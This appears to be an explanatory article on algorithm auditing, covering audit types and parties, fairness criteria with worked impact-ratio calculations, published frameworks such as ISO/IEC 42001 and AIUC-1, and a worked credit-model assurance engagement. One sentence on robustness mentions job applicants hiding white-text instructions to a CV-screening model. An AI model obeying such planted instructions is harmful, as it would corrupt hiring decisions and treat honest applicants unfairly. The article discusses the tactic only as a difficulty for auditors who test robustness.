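# Algorithm auditing: its standards, its auditors and the bodies that oversee them

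## What an algorithm audit is and who takes part in it

In an algorithm audit, someone who is accountable for the result examines an automated system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. Such systems include software that ranks job applicants, social media recommendation feeds and the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Companies audit their own systems. Accounting firms and specialist consultancies audit for a fee, regulators audit under legal powers, and academics and journalists often audit without asking the company. These groups took the term from different sources and expect different things from an audit.

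For example, a software vendor might train a CV-screening tool on past hiring records and license it to a retail chain. The tool scores every incoming CV, and the chain's recruiters interview the applicants with the highest scores. In an audit of this tool, the auditee (the organisation being examined) may be the vendor, the chain or both. The audit criteria are the requirements against which the auditor assesses the auditee, such as a discrimination law or the vendor's own published policy.

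Formal definitions differ mainly in how strict they are. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the criteria. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition, in which an audit is any independent assessment of a named target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim. A team employed by the vendor can count as independent if it did not build the tool. The target must be concrete, so a study of bias in a toy model that the researchers trained themselves does not count. Neither does a fairness paper with no bearing on decisions about a real product.

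*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much narrower "criterion audit", in which an external, independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or similar framework. Each criterion has to be precise enough to be answered unambiguously. The proposal comes from the audit firm BABL AI, which sells audits of this kind.

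### Tests, impact assessments, consulting and certification

A test or evaluation produces a measurement, which an auditor compares with a criterion to judge whether something is wrong. Suppose that 200 women and 200 men apply to the retail chain, and the tool shortlists 60 of the women and 80 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, and their ratio, called the impact ratio, is 0.75. An auditor could apply the American four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and conclude that the tool falls short. The auditor also has to ask whether the vendor measured the right thing. Lam and colleagues point out that the result can change depending on whether the outcome measured is interviews or hires. They also describe a tool that lists applicants over several pages, where recruiters contact those on the first page far more often than the rest.

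Some of the confusion about audits comes from two different uses of the word. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), computer scientists mostly use "audit" for the tests themselves, while people outside the field use it for a broader check on whether a system follows norms and regulations.

An impact assessment predicts a tool's effects, so before switching the tool on, the chain might ask which applicants could lose out and how badly. Organizations usually draw up these assessments in-house and produce an open-ended list of risks in order of priority, whereas an audit ends in a determination such as pass or fail. Some authors also speak of impact evaluations after launch, so the line between prediction and observation is not perfectly clear. An auditor may use the chain's assessment as evidence and judge whether it was done competently.

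A consultant gives advice that the client is free to ignore, such as telling a vendor to drop postcodes from its model's inputs. Many engagements called audits come close to this. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, takes the strict view that without commonly agreed standards an audit can provide only advice, not assurance. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, from the think tank Brookings, applies similar reasoning to an early audit of the hiring-software company HireVue. The auditor read the documentation for one assessment and otherwise discussed possible improvements with staff and outsiders. The paper suggests that under clear standards this work might count only as a "case study or review".

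Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, person or management system meets a standard. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) describes it as the final confirmation, after the auditee has presented its proof. Customers see the certificate, usually without the evidence behind it. A certificate can also become outdated. The vendor may retrain the CV-screening model every week, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes that retraining can introduce new biases. A certificate for one use, such as screening shop assistants, does not carry over to another, such as screening pharmacists.

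### Two traditions behind one word

Social scientists have long used the term "audit study" for a kind of field experiment that detects discrimination. In the best-known version, researchers write fake CVs with equal education and experience, randomly put a name such as Emily on some and Lakisha on others, send them to real employers and count the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Lecture slides from Penn HCI, a university research group, begin its history a decade earlier, with anti-discrimination law in Britain. Researchers keep the experiments simple because the results are often used in court. Research ethics ordinarily requires participants' consent, but researchers don't ask the employers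 for it, because employers who knew about the study would behave differently.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this method to audit internet platforms. They began with the example of SABRE, an American Airlines reservation system used by travel agents across the United States. The airline ranked its own flights above better ones, and its president told Congress that it had built the system for this purpose. In 1984 regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. Such complex code is hard to understand just by reading it, and its behaviour depends on the data it processes. Expert programmers had publicly disagreed about what a published part of Reddit's ranking code did.

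They therefore set out five designs, four of which don't require the code. To audit the CV-screening tool, an auditor could read its source code, survey real applicants about their experience, send it automated queries, submit applications from invented people (the "sock puppet" audit), or recruit many volunteers to apply. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that the vast majority of empirical audits of platforms infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs.

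The move online made audits more adversarial. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so individual landlords had little to fear from them. An algorithm audit usually names one company. Sandvig and colleagues compared it to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry, called it "inherently oppositional" and expected the targets to organise resistance.

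Financial auditing has a different purpose, which is to give investors a professional's opinion on accounts that the company's managers prepare and investors have no practical way to check. The PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, sets out what the opinion must contain in its rule *AS 3101*. The auditor addresses the opinion to the shareholders and the board of directors. It must state that management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor for the opinion, and it must carry the audit firm's signature. The auditor examines a sample of the evidence to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high degree of confidence short of certainty, that the accounts are free of material misstatement. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* provides for a qualified opinion when the accounts are sound except for a particular matter, and an adverse opinion when they are unsound as a whole.

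Lam and colleagues model their criterion audit on this practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also use it as a model in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outsiders with access to confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of the most advanced AI companies.

TikTok has undergone two kinds of audit. In September 2024 the accounting firm KPMG published an assurance report on the platform's compliance with European platform law, one of four such reports that *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) studied TikTok's advertising and its profiling of minors. It belongs to a tradition that relies on simulated users and defines an audit by the harm a system may do to the people it affects. Auditors in that tradition choose their own targets, need no permission and succeed by exposing a problem. Finding no problem proves little, because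 they saw only part of the system. An accounting firm is hired for the audit, works with the company's documents and staff, and must give readers a conclusion they can rely on, whether it is favorable or not.

Scholars disagree about whether both activities should be called audits. Lam and colleagues hold that outside investigations without adequate access are not audits in the conventional sense, and note that journalists seldom call their own work auditing. Birhane and colleagues include work by journalists and civil society in the term. Others merge the two senses. A single passage of *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes auditing first as an experiment to detect discrimination and then as formal assurance that algorithms are legal, ethical and safe.

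The difference matters because each kind of audit has different weaknesses. An outside tester who sends paired CVs to the retail chain can show that the tool treats women worse, but usually cannot show why or how to repair it. An assurance report can explain a great deal but still mislead. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) warns that inadequate audits can hide a bad system's faults and lend it credibility, which critics call audit washing. An applicant who reads that the tool "passed an independent audit" cannot tell from those words what the auditor examined.

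### The parties and what each wants

The vendor of the CV-screening tool knows the most about it, the retail chain knows less, and the regulator and the applicants know less still. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum sees an audit as one way to narrow this gap, because a specialist examines the system and tells the others what they could not find out themselves.

The developer, here the vendor, wants to show that its product works as claimed. Brookings observes that every vendor of hiring software makes strong claims about unbiased models. Buyers therefore have trouble telling vendors apart, which makes a favourable audit a selling point. The vendor's data scientists chose the training data and the definition of a good candidate, and an audit can show them where those choices went wrong. It also takes time they could otherwise spend on new features.

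The deployer, here the retail chain, wants to know whether the tool suits its vacancies and whether using it could put the chain in breach of equality law. It may find that nobody kept the records an auditor would need. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats auditability as a separate property, defined as the design features and organisational processes that make an audit possible.

Regulators want to verify compliance, and they examine the whole decision, not just the model, including whether a recruiter ever overrules a low score. They ask different questions about platforms. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, gives as examples whether a feed amplifies health misinformation or recommends harmful material to children.

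Applicants want to know why the tool turned them down and whether it treated them fairly. They have the most at stake individually but the least influence over the audit. The British regulators heard that even when an audit finds harm, it may lead to too little action, particularly because the people affected have no route to redress.

The auditor has interests too. A commercial auditor needs clients, has a reputation to protect and may be liable for false assurance. ISO calls whoever requests the audit the "audit client". The client may be a regulator or a customer, but it is often the auditee, which then pays for a judgement on its own conduct.

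### First-, second- and third-party audits

In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a customer or contractor with a stake in the organisation, and in a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent outsider. Authors draw the boundaries between these types differently, especially when the audited organisation pays the auditor.

| Who audits the vendor's tool | ISO | *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) | Birhane and colleagues |
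|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own audit team | First party | First party | Internal |
| A consultancy working on the vendor's behalf | First party | Second party | Internal |
| The retail chain, as a customer | Second party | No clear place | Internal |
| An independent certification body that the vendor pays | Third party | Second party | Internal |
| A regulator | Third party | Third party | External |
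| Journalists or academics with no contract | No clear place | Third party | External |

Certification bodies are hard to classify. ISO treats them as third parties because they are independent organisations, while the two academic schemes classify them by their contract with the vendor. Lam and colleagues take a middle position, accepting a paid auditor as independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Readers therefore need to know who paid the auditor, and on what terms, to interpret a claim of "third-party audit".

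Auditors with more access to a system tend to disclose less about it. In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock said that internal teams are well placed to do an excellent job but do not tell the public what they find. Hired contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders without a contract publish their findings but have the least access to the system. No type clearly dominated the small field that *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed. Of 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit, including 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors.

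Auditors who have no contract with a vendor may still have its consent. A vendor may invite academics to test its tool without hiring them, or may learn of their work from press reports. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) describes its study of Uber's pay as external and non-consensual. The study relied on drivers' legal right to request their own data.

### Criteria and auditing standards

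People in the field use "standards" for both audit criteria, which state what the auditee must achieve, and auditing standards, which state how the auditor must work. The PCAOB's rule on opinions refers to both. It allows an auditor to give a clean opinion after conducting the audit under the board's auditing standards and concluding that the company's accounts conform to the applicable financial reporting framework, which supplies the criteria.

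Discussions of algorithms often fail to distinguish criteria from auditing standards. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum lists standards for building algorithms, standards for auditing them and performance standards for their outputs. A rule that training data must represent the population and a threshold for bias in the results are both criteria. A rule that the auditor must run fresh data through the model and compare results across groups is an auditing standard. For the CV-screening tool, a requirement that the vendor disclose impact ratios for women and men is a criterion, and a requirement that the auditor watch the vendor recompute them is an auditing standard.

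Either kind can be missing or weak while the other is sound. If the only criterion is that the vendor disclose its impact ratios, even a careful auditor will have to pass a tool with a disclosed ratio of 0.5. Researchers have raised a related concern that an audit can meet the requirements of New York City's law on hiring tools and still assess bias incompletely. Where auditing standards are missing, two auditors can ask the same question about discrimination and do very different amounts of work to answer it, as Brookings found in two early audits of hiring software. HireVue's auditor relied on documents and conversations, while researchers at Northeastern University examined data and source code from the vendor Pymetrics and tested seven of its models.

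## The principles and standards that systems are audited against

An auditor cannot check a CV-screening tool for "fairness" until someone has decided what the word means for this tool, how to measure it, what result is good enough and what evidence is sufficient. ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use for assurance on anything other than past financial information, requires such criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) applies this test to AI. "The system is fair" fails the test, while a claim that selection rates across groups stay within a defined tolerance can pass. Brown runs the audit firm BABL AI and so has an interest in how AI is audited, but the distinction between the two claims holds whoever does the auditing.

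### From a principle to a criterion

Fairness can be a property of how a tool treats individuals (similar people get similar results) or of how it treats groups. Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*, split the group version again. Under equality of outcome, the tool should select the same share of each group, and the usual measure is the statistical parity difference, which is one selection rate minus the other. Under equality of opportunity, it should be equally accurate for equally able people. The usual measure there is the average odds difference:

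½ × [(TPR of women − TPR of men) + (FPR of women − FPR of men)]

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it shortlists.

The two measures can give conflicting results for the same tool. The earlier tool, which shortlists 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men, has an impact ratio of 0.75 and a statistical parity difference of 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. If 80 of the women and 120 of the men are qualified, and the tool shortlists 60% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones regardless of sex, it picks 48 + 12 = 60 women and 72 + 8 = 80 men. These are the same totals as before, but the average odds difference is zero. Retuning the tool won't remove the conflict, because when both sexes have the same TPR and FPR, the gap in selection rates equals (TPR − FPR) multiplied by the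 gap in the share who are qualified. The selection rates are equal only if the same share of each group is qualified or the tool shortlists qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate.

Choosing between the measures is therefore a value judgement, and it depends on a less visible one about who counts as "qualified". If the vendor took that label from past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated women, then the figure of 80 is too low and the reassuring zero depends on their bias.

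Choosing the threshold is another judgement. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the tool would have had to shortlist 64 women, four more than it did. American federal agencies adopted 0.8 in employment guidelines in 1978 as a workable tolerance rather than deriving it from statistical theory. Koshiyama and colleagues advise designers to set such limits by talking to the business and the end users and studying the field's standards and regulations. The end users of hiring software are recruiters, so this advice does not require designers to consult applicants.

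A criterion also needs to specify how much evidence is enough. If the tool had shortlisted 6 of 20 women and 8 of 20 men, the ratio would again be 0.75, but an even-handed tool would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. With the same selection rates and 200 applicants of each sex, chance alone would do so only about 4% of the time. A usable criterion might therefore read: "In the twelve months before the audit, in every job category with at least 200 applicants of each sex, the lower selection rate was at least 0.8 of the higher, as recomputed from the employer's own logs." Two competent auditors should reach the same answer, although this criterion exempts job categories with fewer than 200 applicants of either sex.

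Koshiyama and colleagues break "robust" into resistance to attack, a safe fallback when something goes wrong, accuracy, and reliability. To test reliability, an auditor could save 1,000 CVs in a second file format, run both sets, and count how many applicants move on or off the shortlist. A limit of ten would be a clear threshold, but setting it would mean deciding that ten people in a thousand may gain or lose an interview because of a file format. Resistance to attack is harder to reduce to a fixed set of tests, because applicants who hide instructions to the model in white text will change their methods once the tests become known.

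Criteria also interact. Koshiyama and colleagues note that reducing bias commonly affects performance, and conclude that trustworthy AI seldom has a "solution", only trade-offs to manage. If separate committees set the fairness and accuracy thresholds, there may be no available tool that meets both.

### What the published frameworks contain

Few auditors devise their criteria from scratch. Professional bodies, governments and standards organisations have published many sets of principles and requirements, though most don't specify the threshold a system must meet to pass.

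The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, issued its *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* in 2022, replacing a list of seven principles from 2017. The nine principles include minimising harm, interpretability, and "contestability and auditability", under which organisations should record data, models and decisions so that others can replicate the results when somebody alleges harm. An auditor can check whether these records exist, but whether a company has minimised harm is debatable, and the statement sets no threshold for it.

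The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more practical. It sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and divides each into outcomes. One outcome under Measure is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The framework is voluntary and deliberately lets its users decide how much risk to tolerate. A vendor could achieve the fairness outcome by documenting a bad result, much as it could satisfy a rule that only required disclosure.

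The framework is also about to change. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft successor for comment, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The draft keeps the four functions. Criteria taken from a government document can change with the government, so a contract that requires a vendor to "follow the NIST framework" now needs to specify the version.

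Two other frameworks are written for auditors. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework* in 2021, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, it lists questions to ask the agency and procedures for the auditor, such as which documents to collect. This makes it the more useful of the American government texts for planning fieldwork, although the agency under audit still chooses its own performance metrics. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised its AI auditing framework in 2024 and organized it around governance, management and internal audit. Most of it explains how internal auditors should do their work, so it is closer to an auditing standard than to a set of criteria.

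Only two of the six sources lead to a certificate. The engineering association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, a programme with separate criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor works out which requirements apply to a given system and its use, the system's owner supplies evidence for each, and a certifier reviews the case before awarding a mark. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which the organisation controls its AI work. An annex lists 38 controls, from which the organisation selects those it needs, and it must justify leaving any out.

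| Source and version | What it contains on bias | What an auditor can return |
|---|---|---|
| ACM principles (2022) | Be aware of possible bias; assess discriminatory harm | A reasoned judgement |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 (2023) | Evaluate bias and document the results | A list of gaps |
| GAO framework (2021) | Identify biases and inequities that the system produces | Findings on each practice |
| IIA framework (2024) | Review management's controls over AI risks, bias included | Internal audit findings |
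| IEEE CertifAIEd | Meet the applicable requirements in a set on bias | Pass or fail, for a system |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Assess effects on individuals and groups by a defined process | Pass or fail, for a management system |

### Two academic schemes

Academics have concentrated on how to divide the subject so that an audit leaves no large gap. Koshiyama and colleagues, two of whom also worked for the company Holistic AI, divide an audit into four areas, each examined at five stages of development. The areas are robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy. The stages are setting up the data and the task, preparing the input variables, choosing the model, reporting its results and putting it into service.

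Each combination gives the auditor something specific to check. For fairness, the auditor of the CV tool would check the balance of men and women in the training data, whether inputs such as postcode stand in for race, any fairness constraints in the model, the bias measurements taken before release, and the monitoring after release. An audit that only computes impact ratios covers one of these five, and could find a disparity without finding where it arose.

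They also define seven levels of access. With full "white box" access, the auditor sees every detail of the model. With "process access", the lowest level, the auditor can only observe the system indirectly. At the levels in between, the auditor cannot see some components, such as the input data, the model's architecture or the objective that the developers trained it to pursue. Some criteria cannot be checked at the lower levels. For example, an auditor cannot confirm that a system obeys a limit on the use of postcodes without seeing its inputs.

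This grid suits a company that builds one model for one purpose. It fits less well when a vendor builds its CV tool on another company's large language model, the kind of general text model behind chatbots. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, proposed three linked audits for that case:

- A governance audit examines the company that develops the language model, including its risk management and its division of responsibilities.
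- A model audit tests the language model itself after its initial training and before release.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model, both for whether it does its stated job lawfully and for its effects on people over time.

Under the scheme, a model audit would test performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. The list omits fairness, which is hard to test at this layer. In the CV example, calculating an impact ratio requires applicants, vacancies and a shortlist, and a general model has none of these until somebody builds a product with it. Results from each layer are meant to inform audits at the others. If a model audit found that answers changed when questions were reworded, the application auditor would have a reason to test reworded CVs. The scheme includes little guidance on what happens when the parties will not share results, and a small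 hiring vendor has no obvious way to make a large model developer share them.

### Certifying a management system and testing a product

Buyers often confuse the certificate from a governance audit with the product test in an application audit. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation. The certification body reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company runs the management system that the standard requires. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence of certification bodies. A product test shows how a particular version of a tool behaved on particular data.

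Suppose the CV vendor has a written policy to measure bias every quarter. It measures 0.75 and records the figure, and the responsible manager reviews and accepts it under the company's own risk limits. Each step can conform to the standard. Brown makes the general point that an organisation can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased results, and that a management system audit "will not catch that".

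The certificate does not show the tool's impact ratio, its error rate or its resistance to attack. It also doesn't show that the company's limits were sensible, because the company set them itself. A company can certify just one division or product line, so a buyer has to read the scope statement to find out whether the certificate covers the tool at all. Even then, it doesn't cover changes the buyer makes. A retail chain that overrides the vendor's default cut-off, for example, has in effect made a new system.

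The certificate still has some value. A company would struggle to get one without records, an incident process and someone in charge of retraining, and these practices continue after the auditor leaves. By contrast, a product test does answer the applicant's question, but only for the version tested.

Product tests also raise questions that accountants have not had to face. A language model may give different answers to the same CV on two runs. According to Brown, it remains unsettled how many runs make a sufficient sample, how to treat variation between groups when the audit is examining that variation, and what counts as a material misstatement when every result is a probability. Brown concludes that buyers need both the management certificate for the organisation and a separate assurance engagement for claims about the system. This conclusion benefits a firm that sells assurance engagements,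 but the hiring example supports it.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

In October 2026 two American organisations began offering a combination of this sort. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is responsible for SOC 2, an examination in which an independent accountant reports on a company's controls over its information systems. Business customers routinely demand a SOC 2 report before giving a software supplier their data. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the institute has opened a consultation on revising them, and *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) gives the closing date as 15 January 2027.

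Unlike SOC 2, the AIUC-1 certification covers the risks specific to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The joint offering combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners describe the offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

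An audit firm and AIUC split the work. The audit firm checks the paperwork and the controls; BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC does the technical testing and repeats it every quarter between annual audits. According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved, the testing involves thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. Desai (2026), whose firm sells this work, calls the offering "a promising step" in *Schellman CEO* and singles out the quarterly retests, but warns that better methods cannot make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence.

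Quarterly retests partly solve the problem of stale certificates. A vendor that retrains weekly will still deploy about a dozen untested versions between tests. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so a buyer has to ask for the latest retest separately.

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to appoint third parties to evaluate the system's robustness to harmful outputs, including bias and deception, at least every three months. An auditor can clearly determine whether this was done. But the requirement as worded specifies only who tests and how often, not what score is good enough. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls in the Safety and Society domains.

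Zeltser's larger worry is the structure of the scheme. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to submit for certification, and the vendor also picks its auditor. AIUC writes the framework, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, relies on certification bodies that outside accreditors have checked. Zeltser likens the arrangement to credit rating agencies, whose inflated ratings of the companies that paid them contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance creates the opposite incentive, because the company would have to pay for the failures of agents it had wrongly certified. This is a serious reply for losses that a policy covers, such as a customer's claim for damages, but it is much weaker for harm that never leads to a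 claim, as when a rejected applicant never learns the reason and does not sue.

KPMG has nevertheless had its own AI agent certified under the scheme and has joined the AIUC-1 consortium, a group of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape the standard. Such people are mostly buyers of AI, so they have reason to want strict tests, but KPMG can now also influence the criteria as a certified company.

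### Common criteria or criteria for each sector

AIUC-1 is a single set of controls meant to serve AI agents in any business. Shared criteria help buyers compare products. A retail chain comparing three CV tools learns little if each vendor passed an audit against criteria it chose itself. Shared criteria also help auditors. Under ISAE 3000, criteria from a recognised body are presumed suitable, whereas an auditor who uses criteria made for a single engagement has to defend them. Brown reports that in the first audits under the European Union's platform law, criteria for how algorithms behave were largely absent, and each audit firm devised its own.

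Several organisations are working on shared criteria. European bodies are writing standards to accompany the EU's AI law. In the United States, NIST is drafting templates for public documentation of AI systems and plans to give them to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NYSSCPA's *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2025) summarises a call for the accounting profession to help develop criteria for AI assurance.

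The objection to shared standards is that their most important parts do not transfer from one use to another. Brown, who wants more established criteria, concedes that measures of bias vary with the use, the community and the law. A cancer-screening model that misses one case in ten has the same error rate as a CV tool that overlooks one good applicant in ten, but regulators should set different thresholds for them. An impact ratio between men and women makes sense for job applicants, but a bank's fraud detector should flag fraud where it occurs, even if the rates differ between groups. Its auditors should instead compare how often it blocks honest customers in each group.

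Sector regulators have begun to tailor standards to their own industries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. OCC (2026) builds on rules that banks already follow for their statistical models, sorts systems into tiers of risk, and includes components on permitted use, human control, testing and internal audit. Much of it would not apply to hospitals. Similarly, NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon Framework of August 2026 sets out four stages by which an organisation designs its own evaluation, in place of what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests".

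Supporters of tailoring tend to overlook two problems. An organisation that designs its own evaluation can design one it will pass, and a vendor that sells to banks, shops and hospitals may face three audits of one model. The four steps from principle to criterion offer a way to decide which parts of an audit to standardise. The formula for an impact ratio, the minimum sample and the rule that the auditor recompute the figure from original logs can be the same everywhere, since none of them depends on the sector. The choice of measure and threshold involves value judgements, so it should be made by someone who knows the sector and answers to the people the system affects.

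## How an audit runs from scope to signed opinion

Once somebody has chosen a measure and a threshold, an auditor checks whether the system meets them and reports the result in a form that others can rely on. Accountants do this under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general assurance standard that Brown applied to AI criteria. It comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which also writes the international rules for financial audits. Lam and colleagues divide their criterion audit into five steps. The auditor scopes the target, reviews documents from the auditee, verifies the evidence, publishes a report and issues a certificate recording the outcome. ISAE 3000 covers more of the start and end of an engagement, including when an auditor should decline the work.

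A hypothetical lender uses a credit-scoring model to approve or decline applications for small loans without human review. A bank that may finance the loans wants an independent opinion on the system first.

### Accepting the work and fixing the claim

Before accepting an audit, the firm checks that it has no conflict of interest, that its team understands both assurance work and credit models, and that it can expect to get the evidence it needs. A lender might offer interviews but refuse to share its decision logs. If the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion without them, the IAASB forbids the firm to accept the job as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it. If the firm accepts, it records the terms in an engagement letter.

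The auditor then settles the scope, using interviews or a questionnaire. For the lender, the scope covers version 4.2 of the system and every application from January to June 2026, including those that other software rejects before the model scores them.

The bank's draft contract sets two criteria. Fewer than 0.1% of decisions may depart from the lender's written credit policy, and the approval rate for women must be at least 0.90 of the rate for men. An auditor may also need criteria for how the lender produced its figures. For audits under New York City's law on hiring tools, Lam and colleagues wrote eight criteria on the bias calculation, three on governance and three on risk assessment, although the law explicitly requires only the calculation. Their criteria require the auditee, for instance, to justify its choice of outcome and to show that whoever is accountable for bias can influence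 changes to the product.

Next, the lender's management puts its claim in writing: "From January to June 2026, version 4.2 decided 40,000 applications. Fewer than 0.1% of decisions departed from our credit policy. Women's approval rate was 0.93 times men's." Under IDW PS 861, the German auditors' standard for AI systems, the auditor similarly starts from the company's description of its system and an accompanying statement by its legal representatives, according to Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024).

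An auditor can also measure the system directly instead of checking management's figures. Lam and colleagues allow both approaches but base their procedure on checking the auditee's own tests. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may not be independent enough to judge their own work, and that checking is more efficient for companies with many algorithms. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The lender's auditor does both, checking management's figures and testing a fresh sample of decisions.

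### Gathering and verifying evidence

The IAASB lists seven kinds of procedure: inspection, observation, confirmation, recalculation, re-performance, analytical procedures (such as looking for unexpected trends) and inquiry. At the lender, the auditor inspects the record of model changes, recalculates the approval ratio from the logs and reruns version 4.2 on stored applications. A credit bureau confirms that the debts in the lender's files match its own records. The auditor does not tell the lender in advance which applications it will check, because management could tidy up those files.

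The logs contain 42,000 applications, 2,000 more than management claimed. An identity check had declined the extra 2,000 as "incomplete" before they reached the model, often because the applicant had changed surname and the documents did not match. Women submitted 1,500 of these applications and men submitted 500.

Management had counted 8,960 approvals among 16,000 women (56%) and 14,400 among 24,000 men (60%), which gives its ratio of 0.93. With the missing applications included, the lender approved 8,960 of 17,500 women (51.2%) and 14,400 of 24,500 men (58.8%). The ratio falls to 0.87, below the required 0.90.

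The auditor also asks management to sign a statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. If management refuses, or the auditor has good reason to doubt the signatories, the auditor must reconsider how far to trust the other evidence management provided. The missing applications raise that doubt here, because management may have left them out deliberately.

### How many tests an opinion needs

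To test the claim about errors, the auditor draws decisions at random from all 42,000 and compares each with the result that the credit policy requires. Suppose the true error rate is *p* and the auditor tests *n* independent decisions. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

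After 300 tests without an error, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Putting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free tests. In both cases, the number of tests is about 3 divided by the error rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the sample contains one error, the auditor needs about 4,740 tests to put the rate below 0.1%, and if it contains two, about 6,300.

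A good system can easily fail such a test. If the lender's true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance of completing 3,000 tests without an error is only about 22%. To give such a system a fair chance, an auditor has to plan for a larger sample and allow some errors in it.

The bound also applies only to cases like those sampled. If self-employed people make up 5% of applicants, a sample of 3,000 will include about 150 of them, and the bound for that group is 2%. If the lender starts advertising to students in July, the sample gives no bound for students. The tests must be independent too. Thousands of decisions from one afternoon could all be correct because an unreliable data feed happened to be working that day.

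In this example, the auditor tests 3,000 decisions and finds no errors. The identity check rejected mostly women, but it followed the credit policy, so its rejections do not count as errors.

### Which errors matter

Auditors call an error material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended readers. If the lender had left out only 20 women's applications, the ratio would have changed from 0.933 to 0.932, which would not have affected the bank's decisions. Leaving out 2,000 moves the ratio across the contract's threshold, so that omission is material. The IAASB requires auditors to keep a running list of uncorrected errors, except clearly trivial ones, because small errors can be material together.

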